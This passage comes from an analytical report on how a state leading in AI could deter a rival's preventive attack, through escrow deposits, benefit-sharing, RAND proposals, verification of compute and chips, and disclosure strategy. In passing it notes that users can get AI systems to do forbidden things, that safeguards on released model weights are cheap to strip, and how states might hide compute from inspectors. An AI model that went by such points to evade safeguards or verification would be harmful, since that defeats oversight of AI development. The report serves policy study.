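In the running example, the deposit would have to stay above 1.5 times the yearly stake. Chips lose value as newer ones appear, so the leading state would have to keep adding to the deposit. The deposit would also have to be larger if the leading state doubted that the host country would act. If the leading state saw only an even chance of losing the deposit, it would have to leave 3 times the yearly stake. A powerful state might take the deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host country and its rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

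Another penalty would be for the leading state's own assets to lock or degrade automatically after it launched a first strike. Patell and Guest use "first strike" to mean an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival might fake evidence of an attack to disable the leading state's systems.

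Foreclosure guarantees would remove the leading state's ability to dominate instead of making domination less attractive. For example, the state could build AI systems without the most threatening capabilities, or systems that refused to help dominate another country even when their own government asked. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or that stop working inside a rival's territory. If the trailing state could be sure of such a guarantee, it would have no reason to fear for its survival, whatever the leading state's intentions.

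Nobody yet knows how to provide this certainty. Developers can't reliably stop users from getting AI systems to do forbidden things. The trailing state would also have to verify that there are no secret AI systems, which is hard. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee that successors could never remove would make mistakes in the original design very hard to fix. Patell and Guest expect weapons with a geographic limit to be easier to agree on than weapons that have to recognise an attack, because a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

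The United States is unlikely to accept escrow or automatic penalties today, because it would be giving up part of its sovereignty. It might accept them if the risk of a preventive attack looked much greater.

### What the United States could do soon

For the near future, Patell and Guest propose a package of smaller measures. Regular diplomacy would give other governments some evidence of American intentions and help American officials learn whether they were believed. Private assurances are easy to give insincerely, so diplomacy is mainly useful for negotiating and monitoring stronger commitments. Repeated meetings also help with the type-shift problem, because each new administration can renew the promise.

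AI developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they intend their AI systems to behave. The government could make these principles harder to remove by requiring audits and a public process for changing them. Chips could contain mechanisms that limit what AI systems can do, although these might take several years to develop.

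The president could also appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require the government to consult it before using force against another country, and could close exceptions that let a president delay or limit reports of covert action. The wording of these laws would matter. For example, a bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A short attack by AI-enabled weapons might fall outside that definition.

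New weapons designed with AI would probably come under the secrecy rules that protect the Defense Department's most sensitive programmes. Patell and Guest suggest ending a waiver that limits what Congress learns about some of these programmes, and pledging to use such weapons only in response to aggression. They admit this might backfire, because a rival could infer that such weapons were coming.

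None of these measures comes close to a penalty of 1.5 times the yearly stake. Patell and Guest reply that partial reassurance may be enough. A foreign government may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose the trailing government thinks domination would be five times as bad as war, and therefore attacks only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. If it gives each of these three conditions a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of domination is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent, and it attacks. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 50 percent, the chance of domination falls to 18 percent, and it does not attack.

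This reply is plausible for now, but it relies partly on doubts about the advantage, which further progress in AI could remove. If the trailing government became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, its estimate of American intentions would have to fall from 60 percent to below 20 percent. The measures in the package seem too weak to change it that much. The same progress would make the package more urgent, since a government has little reason to attack while it considers a decisive advantage far-fetched.

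A more generous promise can prevent an attack even if the trailing state trusts it less. If the leading state promises 0.40 a year instead of 0.30, the trailing state does at least as well by not attacking as long as it thinks the chance of a broken promise is 40 percent or less, since 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

### Sharing the gains

Benefit-sharing can reduce the need for trust if the trailing state receives some of its share early. In the running example, giving it the whole first year's stake lowers the guarantee it needs in later years from 0.30 to about 0.22 a year, because 1 + 0.9 × 0.22/(1 − 0.9) is roughly 3.0, the value of an attack. Without a guarantee it can expect only 0.15, so a penalty for breaking the promise is still needed, but the penalty now has to exceed only about 0.72 times the yearly stake, less than half as much as before. An early transfer and a penalty therefore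 work better together than either does alone.

A leading state might also transfer durable assets worth more than one year's stake. If its rival received benefits worth 1.65 times the yearly stake before the advance, the leading state would need no later guarantee, since 1.65 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.0. An asset counts towards this total only if the leading state cannot take it back.

Money is the easiest benefit to divide and schedule. The trailing state can keep what it has already received, as long as the leading state doesn't control the bank that holds it. But the trailing state still has to trust its rival to make the remaining payments, and the leading state can't easily stop it from spending the money on weapons.

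Access to the leading state's AI models could be very valuable, but the provider can cut it off overnight, probably when the trailing state needs it most. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would be permanent, but the recipient could then remove the model's safeguards, which Patell and Guest note takes few resources. The weights would also become less valuable as the leading state built better models.

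Computing power is harder to take back if the chips are in the trailing state's own territory. But the trailing state could also use those chips to build its own AI, including for military use, which is the main objection to selling advanced chips to China. Putting the chips in a third country is a compromise. The leading state could not simply switch them off, but the trailing state would depend on the host staying neutral.

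Joint projects could produce benefits that neither government could withdraw. Once both countries know how to make a vaccine, for example, the leading state can't take that knowledge back. Patell and Guest argue that publicising AI's use against disease and other global problems could make American progress look less threatening. But a vaccine does not compensate a government that fears for its independence, and some governments resent aid that looks like charity.

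### When transfers strengthen the rival

Benefit-sharing can help solve the commitment problem by making the trailing state stronger, although a common and reasonable objection is that this state could then demand more. Suppose a transfer of chips raises the trailing state's later chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.43. The leading state would then have to offer at least 0.23 a year, because the trailing state could get that much by fighting. Together with the whole first year's stake, this is enough to prevent an attack without the trailing state having to trust anyone.

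The leading state would be giving up part of its advantage. If it gave up too much, it might start to fear its own decline and so have a motive for preventive attack too.

Powell discusses a similar problem in bargaining over territory that has military value, such as the Golan Heights. He reports Fearon's result that such bargaining need not end in war if small concessions cause only small changes in military power. Bargaining can fail when one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. In AI, handing over model weights or a large shipment of chips might cause a similarly abrupt change, while hours of access to a model are easier to increase gradually.

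Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009) make the most optimistic case for gradual concessions in *The slippery slope of concession*. They show that the likely loser of a conflict can always avoid it by making a series of small concessions, each of which it will still want to make when the time comes. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) likewise find in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* that a continuous stream of payments appeases a potential aggressor better than a lump sum, even if the payments shift the balance of power.

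A variation on the running example shows why a series of payments can work. Suppose the trailing state's chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.35 in five yearly steps instead of all at once. The table gives the smallest payment that would keep the peace each year, assuming the leading state never pays more than it has to.

| Year | Trailing state's chance of winning | Yearly value of attacking | Payment that prevents an attack |
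|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 6 onwards | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each payment covers what attacking that year would be worth to the trailing state, plus compensation for the power it will lose before the next payment. The leading state has a reason to pay every time, because the trailing state could otherwise still attack at that year's odds, and paying costs the leading state less than a war. Neither government has to trust the other beyond the current year, but the schedule works only because power shifts gradually.

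The theorists' results also depend on conditions that may not hold between the United States and China. Hirshleifer and colleagues assume that both sides discount the future at the same rate and have common knowledge, meaning both know the relevant facts and know that the other knows them. A leading government thinking about the next election might consider a schedule generous even though a rival planning for decades would find it too small. Schwarz and Sonin find that a lasting agreement may be impossible if the parties dislike risk. Even the press release for the 2009 study, *How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict* (2009), warns that appeasement can be dangerous where inequities are clear and specific.

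Hirshleifer's result is also difficult to apply to AI because the concessions in that study come from the side that expects to lose a conflict. After the advance, that would be the trailing state, which might attack to avoid a future of repeated concessions. Here the leading state has to make the payments, and it will keep making them only while its rival can still threaten it.

### RAND's proposals

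Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would make this promise official doctrine, be more open about its military posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

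Mazarr thinks promises would not be enough because the two governments trust each other too little. He also recommends that the United States improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and make its infrastructure and society better able to survive attacks. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium". A promise not to attack would help most if the danger is that the leading state might strike to preserve its monopoly. It would do less to reassure a trailing state that expects to lose influence even if no one attacks it.

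Mazarr is optimistic because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to reach some fields much sooner than others. If he is right, the five-year schedule is a better model than the single leap, and modest concessions may be enough. He adds that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. But he accepts that a single clear threshold could change their minds, and that leaders might act on a belief in rapid change even if it was mistaken.

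Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy relies much less on promises. Besides a more resilient AI industry, they want the United States to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The strategy does not restrict the pace of AI development. One advantage is that the United States could begin it without anyone else's agreement.

In the running example, resilience prevents an attack only if it lowers the trailing state's current chance of winning more than its later chance. Suppose the leading state hardens its data centres, which lowers the trailing state's current chance from 0.50 to 0.42 but leaves its chance after the advance at 0.35. An attack is then worth 0.22 a year to the trailing state, and handing over the first year's stake is enough to prevent it. But if hardening also lowers the later chance by the same amount, to 0.27, the trailing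 state can expect only 0.07 a year after the advance, and attacking is again its better option. A leading state that makes itself safer therefore still has to consider what the trailing state will be left with. Keeping both sides able to retaliate, as Mazarr emphasises, helps because a trailing state that can still do serious harm after the advance has more influence over its later share.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models the race itself rather than the temptation to attack. Two countries each choose between developing AGI carefully and racing. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either country races, both lose *c*, because racing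 makes disaster more likely.

If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better to race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. If the product is less than *c*, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 1.5. Two careful countries can expect 6 each, but one that races alone can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1.5 = 6.9, so both are tempted to race. Now suppose the winner has to give the loser 2. The payoffs become 8 and 4, and racing alone brings 5.7, less than the 6 each country can still expect if both are careful. The transfer narrows the gap between winning and losing by 4, because the winner gives up 2 and the loser gains 2. Benefit-sharing could therefore slow the race as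 well as make an attack less tempting.

Even with the transfer, either country does better to race if it expects the other to race, so caution is not certain and each needs a way to check what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version where the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the example without a transfer, racing alone brings an extra 0.9 if AGI arrives that round. If the chance of this is 10 percent, mutual caution is stable as long as its value in a round without AGI exceeds that of racing alone by more than 0.1. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the difference must exceed 0.9. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

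The model ends when AGI arrives and assumes that the loser will receive *B*, so it doesn't explain why a winner would hand over the promised 2 when no rounds remain to punish it for refusing. This is the same commitment problem, and the leading state would still need to pay in advance, post a deposit or face a rival strong enough to insist on payment. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries have the same payoffs and information, but a country that thinks it is far behind may see the choice very differently.

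### Signs that a promise is failing

Patell and Guest warn that a state may not discover whether its rival believes its promises until it is too late. What the rival does is better evidence than a polite reception, because a government planning an attack also has reason to seem reassured. If the trailing state keeps mapping its rival's data centres, placing malicious code in their networks and moving its own AI facilities underground as the advance approaches, it probably doesn't expect to receive its promised share. Another bad sign is a trailing government that readily trades large future benefits for small immediate ones, unless it is short of money.

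The leading state may also weaken the promise without openly breaking it. It might miss a deposit, add conditions to payments, exempt its own agencies from the limits on AI, or let the escrow's value lag behind its economic growth. A new president who declines to repeat a predecessor's pledge also creates doubt about whether the promise will be kept. Trailing governments will probably notice such changes long before the leading state thinks it has broken its promise.

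Benefit-sharing can fail in the opposite way, by making the trailing state more ambitious. Rising demands alone do not prove this, since a stronger government will ask for more in almost any bargain. A more worrying sign is the trailing state diverting the chips or money to its armed forces and then threatening war over issues the agreement had settled. The leading state can limit the damage by delivering the benefits in instalments. Instalments are also safer for the trailing state if power shifts slowly, because it can respond to a missed instalment while it still has a reasonable chance of winning a war.

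## Deciding what to disclose and how to verify it

Transparency can prevent an attack based on a mistake. Suppose the trailing state in the running example believes that its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.50 to 0.35 after the leading state's advance, when it will really fall only to 0.45. If the leading state can prove this, the trailing state can expect 0.25 per year after the advance instead of 0.15. Giving the trailing state 0.75 this year then makes up for the loss, because 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0, the value of an attack. Without the proof, even the whole of this year's stake would be too little.

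If the fall to 0.35 is real, more evidence will only make the trailing state more certain of it. A government can also open its files to show that it has no plan to dominate its rival, but the type-shift problem remains, since the next president may have other plans.

A leading state that fears an attack has a reason to understate its lead, so what it discloses is unlikely to change its rival's mind unless the rival can check it.

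### Four things a state could disclose

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checks on declared uses of computing power from checks on undeclared uses. For declared uses, inspectors need to confirm that a model came from the reported work and has the properties the developer claims. For undeclared uses, they need to confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work and that nobody has hidden data centres. This scheme suits computing power and model capabilities better than safety incidents and intended uses, which leave fewer physical traces.

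| What the state discloses | Who could check it, and how | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rival intelligence agencies can look for large data centres by satellite and trace chip sales. A joint inspectorate could compare chip inventories with power use and network traffic. | Some sites may be hidden. |
| Model capabilities | Evaluators whom both governments trust could test the model and re-run part of the work that produced it. | The developer may hold back its strongest model, and results go out of date quickly. |
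| Safety incidents | Outside victims and whistleblowers can report them. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts with computer logs. | An accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside it. |
| Intended uses | Other governments can study doctrine, budgets and deployments. Inspectors could check whether declared computing work fits the stated purpose. | The same model can serve civilian and military purposes, and intentions change. |

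A good test result provides little assurance if the developer uses a different model from the one tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats the authenticity of model evaluations as a separate problem. Intended uses are the hardest of the four to check, unless a foreclosure guarantee could replace a claim about intentions with one about what a machine can do.

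### How knowing a rival's capabilities affects safety

What a state knows about its rival also affects how carefully it develops AI. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability *x*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

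e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead in performance matters. If *m* is 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever its lead. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival succeeds. If the technology fails, the result is a disaster and both states get 0.

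Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own (private information), or each knows both (public information). A disclosure that both sides believe moves them from private to public information, and its effect depends on what it reveals about the gap between their capabilities. When information is public and *m* is extremely high, the leading state chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1, and wins. If *η* is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows the leader to be completely safe. A gap of 0.45 brings a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 brings a 90 percent chance, because a state with a rival close behind sacrifices safety to stay ahead.

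When information is private, the least capable states take the most risk because they assume their rival is probably stronger. Disclosure can then help by showing a weak state that it has no realistic chance of winning. Overall, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (*μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9), the safer option switches from public to private information at *m* = 6. They expect races to become more decisive as research matures, so a disclosure that would reduce risk early on could increase it near the end.

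They illustrate this with two races between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible figures might have prevented this build-up. But the space race started when the launch of Sputnik demonstrated a real, though slight, Soviet lead. Both cases are weak tests of the model, because neither the number of missiles nor the speed of a space programme measures safety.

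A government worried about preventive attack has another reason to be cautious about disclosure, because revealing a large gap could make an accident less likely but an attack more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention such attacks but model only accidents. In their model, a large gap that everyone knows about is reassuring because the leader has room to be careful. But a large gap also makes a preventive attack tempting.

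### How inspections can help an attacker

A rival usually needs some access to check a disclosure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this access is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons. They model one state that could arm in secret and another that wants to make sure it doesn't. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, which the paper calls the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

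A numerical example shows how the requirements interact. Suppose the stake is worth 1 a year, or 10 over all future years with δ = 0.9. War would leave the inspecting state with 5 and the inspected state with 2, and would destroy the other 3. The inspecting state can therefore offer at most 3 as a reward for not arming. If the inspected state armed in secret and succeeded, it would have 8, a gain of 6. Each year's attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, inspectors detect it with probability τ. Assuming that a broken agreement leads to war, the inspected state complies if

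δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × 3 ≥ δλ × 6 − 0.1.

The left side is the reward it expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Inspectors need to catch only about 20 percent of failed attempts if λ is 0.2, but about 93 percent if λ is 0.5.

The security requirement also becomes stricter as λ rises. If war is initially worth 5 to the inspectors' government, Coe and Vaynman's formula allows what the inspectors learn to raise that value to at most about 6.9 when λ is 0.2, but only to about 5.1 when λ is 0.5. A technology that a state could develop quickly in secret therefore requires closer inspection and leaves less room for leaks.

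Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq before the 2003 war. The United States could not be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons without inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. Those inspections would also have helped the people Washington was encouraging to overthrow him. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is hard to establish because Washington was already trying to remove the regime, but the case shows that refusing inspectors is weak evidence of cheating.

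Other governments avoided the problem by choosing what to limit and how to check it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. In the 1980s, American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time. They instead proposed inspecting a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. This helped make possible the treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles.

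Large data centres are as easy to spot as warships, but they contain many secrets unrelated to any agreement. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might want to see the chip inventory, the connections between chips, the network traffic and the work the chips are doing. They could learn where a country's computing bottlenecks are and which sites support its national security. A trailing state could use this knowledge to choose targets. If that raised its chance of winning a war today from 0.50 to 0.60, an attack would be worth 0.40 a year to it instead of 0.30, and the leading state would have to guarantee it a larger share to prevent the attack.

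Inspecting from a distance reduces the danger but does not remove it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that information that helps a state monitor an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley adds that even a series of narrow reports could reveal a laboratory's schedule, especially once AI can combine them with satellite images and hiring records. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that he can only guess whether this would work against a determined government.

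### What inspectors can verify so far

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But in 2025 many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expected that states could get around the hardware methods until research had advanced considerably. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews much sooner, though it is unclear how well these would work against a small, loyal group.

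Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious of the hardware proposals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a separate processor attached to each AI chip that would let others verify claims about what the chip had done or would do. A secure enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. A state could use these devices to show that its data centres had followed agreed rules on training AI, without handing over its models.

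Each government would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together, or that each could supply its own processor, with the device locking if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take random devices apart. If they sampled one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. This would be useful against a state that wanted to train a large model in secret, but would do little against a thief, who might need only one compromised device to steal a model and would have a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding its inspection.

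The technology was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote. They thought early versions might be improvised, and that existing commercial security chips would often not be secure enough for rival states to rely on. Governments would also need to oversee chip production and keep track of AI chips that lacked the device.

Research in 2026 has addressed narrower problems. Re-running AI work often gives slightly different numbers, which a cheating developer can use as an excuse when results don't match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes reporting enough detail to reproduce the results exactly, so that the developer either passes or fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that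 power readings alone leave some ambiguity about what a cluster is doing, which inspectors can reduce by re-running declared work on their own hardware. All three methods require inspectors to know where the computers are.

### Looking for a hidden project

A state can show that a known data centre followed the rules by letting inspectors in, but to show that it has no other data centre, it would have to let them look everywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore argue that finding hidden computing power is the part of verification most likely to fail. Tracking new chips is easier because a few companies make nearly all of them, but many existing chips are unaccounted for. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace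 most of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner.

Data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, have unusual cooling equipment that satellites can reliably spot. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study based on public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But if a state hides its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

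How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Some proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips could complete 10²⁵ operations in about a month but would need about eight years for 10²⁷. With 100,000 chips, a state could reach 10²⁷ in less than ten months. Better algorithms will make smaller sites more dangerous, because developers will need less computing power to reach the same capability.

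Several imperfect detection methods may together be enough to deter cheating. If satellites, whistleblowers and spies each had an independent 30 percent chance of finding a hidden project each year, the chance that at least one would find it that year would be 66 percent. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, that would deter cheating if a secret project had a 20 percent chance of succeeding each year, but not if it had a 50 percent chance.

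How much doubt to accept is partly a political decision. Daley recalls the 1963 negotiations on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### An honest disclosure that backfires

The trailing state may be underestimating its rival's lead. Suppose its chance of winning will fall from 0.50 to 0.35, but it expects a fall only to 0.45. It would accept 0.75 of the yearly stake this year and 0.25 in each later year. The leading government, hoping to build trust, then invites its rival's experts to test an unreleased model, and they work out that the chance will fall to 0.35. To keep the peace, the leading state would now have to hand over 1.65 times the yearly stake this year, which is impossible. The test has given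 the trailing state a reason to attack that it did not have before, even though nobody lied or made a threat.

The leading state could try to keep its lead secret until the advance was complete. It would then give up 0.75 this year and 0.15 a year afterward, which comes to 2.1 over all future years, and keep 7.9. If it told the truth and made a guarantee its rival believed, it would have to give up 3.0 and keep 7. If its rival discovered the secret before receiving the 0.75 and attacked, the leading state would get only 3, assuming that war also does it damage of 0.2 a year. Secrecy is therefore the better gamble only if the chance of discovery is below about 18 percent.

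If the leading state can't make its guarantee believable, however, revealing its lead results in war, while secrecy at least offers a chance of avoiding it. A government with a large lead should therefore arrange the penalty, deposit or early transfer before it reveals how large the lead is. Some governments won't want to reveal it even then. Daley notes that a state expecting its lead to bring lasting dominance has little reason to warn its rival.

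The result also depends on whether the disclosure is about present or future strength. Suppose the experts also learn that the leading state can already defend itself better than they thought, so the trailing state's chance of winning today is 0.40 rather than 0.50. An attack is then worth only 0.20 a year, and a payment of 0.65 this year is enough to prevent it.

### What to disclose first

Before disclosing anything, the leading state should estimate what its rival already believes. It should first disclose facts that make the danger look smaller than the rival thinks, that the rival can check from outside, and that would not help the rival choose targets. The total computing power of sites that satellites can already see is a good candidate. Most safety incidents are also good candidates because both governments have reason to fear losing control of AI. However, a report of an AI system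 breaking into protected networks may also reveal a new weapon. Statements about intended uses can come early because they are easy to make, but for the same reason they will not reassure anyone much.

Detailed test results should come later. If they show a larger lead than the rival expects, the leading state should put its guarantee in place before releasing them. If they show a very close race near its end, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests keeping exact rankings private, since both states might cut corners if they knew them. Details of backup power supplies and network layouts should stay secret throughout, because they are much more useful for planning an attack than for checking an agreement.

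Disclosure may be making matters worse if a rival asks where equipment is located when a total would answer its question, or if attempts to break into the listed sites increase. It is harder to interpret a rival's demands for more access after every clean inspection, without new evidence, because they may come from domestic opponents of the agreement rather than officials planning an attack. A rival that shortens its safety tests after learning how close the two sides are has probably decided to race.

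The most worrying sign is that the rival's officials stop disputing the figures and start asking how soon the advance will happen. They probably believe the figures by then, and more data will not reassure them. The leading state should then withhold further test results and negotiate over payments and guarantees. It should still send the reports it has already promised, because a sudden silence could look like preparation for an attack.

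## Changing what the trailing state counts as a loss

In the running example, the leading state has to guarantee its rival 0.30 of the stake each year, because that is what an attack is worth to a government that weighs gains and losses equally. Leaders who judge an offer by how far it falls short of some reference point may settle for less than 0.30 or hold out for more. Reframing is an attempt to change that reference point without changing the terms. A diplomat might encourage the trailing government to compare an offer with the share it has today instead of the parity it once hoped for.

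### Which reference points a government may hold

Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, added prospect theory to Fearon's bargaining model and compared four kinds of reference point. A government may feel entitled to a share that matches its power, to an equal share, to roughly what it already has, or to everything. How a government bargained depended on both its own reference point and the other side's. Bargaining could fail even when both sides had complete information.

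Governments may also judge their losses against a past position. Taliaferro, who studied great powers' risky interventions in distant regions, suggests that senior officials persist with them because they refuse to accept losses of power, status or prestige. Other governments judge their losses against a goal, so one that has promised its public first place in AI may count second place as a loss, even if the country is richer than ever.

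In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), Levy reports experiments in which people adjusted their reference points to gains at once but to losses slowly. He credits Jervis's *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992), among others, with pointing out the instant adjustment to gains. Levy expects political leaders to behave similarly, taking excessive risks both to defend what they have just won and to recover what they have lost.

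*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes how this could work after one country takes territory from another. The winner soon regards the territory as its own, while the loser still thinks of the old border as the rightful one. Each then sees the other's preferred outcome as a loss and is willing to gamble to avoid it. A lead in AI could have the same effect. The leading government would come to see its advantage as normal within months, while its rival might go on treating parity as normal for years.

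### Why both sides overvalue what they concede

Negotiators tend to treat their own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. Levy calls the result concession aversion and expects it to make settlements rarer than rationalist theories predict. Kahneman and Renshon describe two countries that each cut their arsenals by 10 percent. If each weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, each would want its rival to cut by about 20 percent in return for its own 10, so no pair of cuts can satisfy both.

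Loss aversion doesn't apply to everything a government owns. People show little reluctance to part with goods they hold only for trading, and Kahneman and Renshon say the same of territory a state has seized to bargain with. A government may therefore be less resistant to giving up some of its AI chips or access to its models if it acquired them to trade rather than to use.

A loss frame may also change what a government wants from an agreement. Berejekian (1997), in *The Gains Debate*, proposes that states which see themselves as gaining avoid risk and care about absolute gains (how much they get), while states which see themselves as losing accept risk and care about relative gains (how much they get compared with others). Suppose a joint AI programme would double the trailing state's income from 3 to 6 but raise the leading state's from 7 to 20, widening the gap between them from 4 to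 14. On Berejekian's account, the trailing state would welcome the programme if it saw itself as gaining, but might reject it if it saw itself as losing.

Berejekian tested the idea on the European Community's behaviour in negotiations over the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and found that it correctly predicted when and how the Community's preferences changed. This is only one case, and no party to the negotiations was considering an attack. But it suggests one reason a generous offer of benefit-sharing might fail with a government that feels it is falling behind.

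### The running example with loss aversion

Suppose the trailing state attacks now, with an even chance of winning. Victory leaves it with 0.8 a year (the whole stake minus 0.2 in damage) and defeat leaves it with −0.2. Let *r* be its reference point. An outcome *x* above *r* is worth (*x* − *r*)^0.88, and an outcome below *r* is worth −2(*r* − *x*)^0.88. The 2 is the weight on losses, and the exponent, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, produces diminishing sensitivity. The calculation leaves out people's tendency to misjudge probabilities, to keep it simple.

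If the trailing state measures from an equal share, *r* is 0.5. Victory is then a gain of 0.3 and defeat a loss of 0.7, so an attack is worth

0.5 × 0.3^0.88 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.7^0.88 = −0.557.

A certain loss of 0.234 feels equally bad, because 2 × 0.234^0.88 is also 0.557. The trailing state will therefore accept any certain share above 0.5 − 0.234, or about 0.27.

If the trailing state instead measures gains and losses from what it would have after a victory, *r* is 0.8. Victory is then neither a gain nor a loss, defeat is a loss of 1, and an attack is worth −1. A certain loss of 0.455 feels equally bad, so the state demands 0.8 − 0.455, or about 0.35.

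| Reference point | What the trailing state measures from | Smallest certain share it prefers to attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | The share it expects after its rival's advance | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | Its present share, if that is 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | An equal share | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | What victory would leave it | 0.35 |

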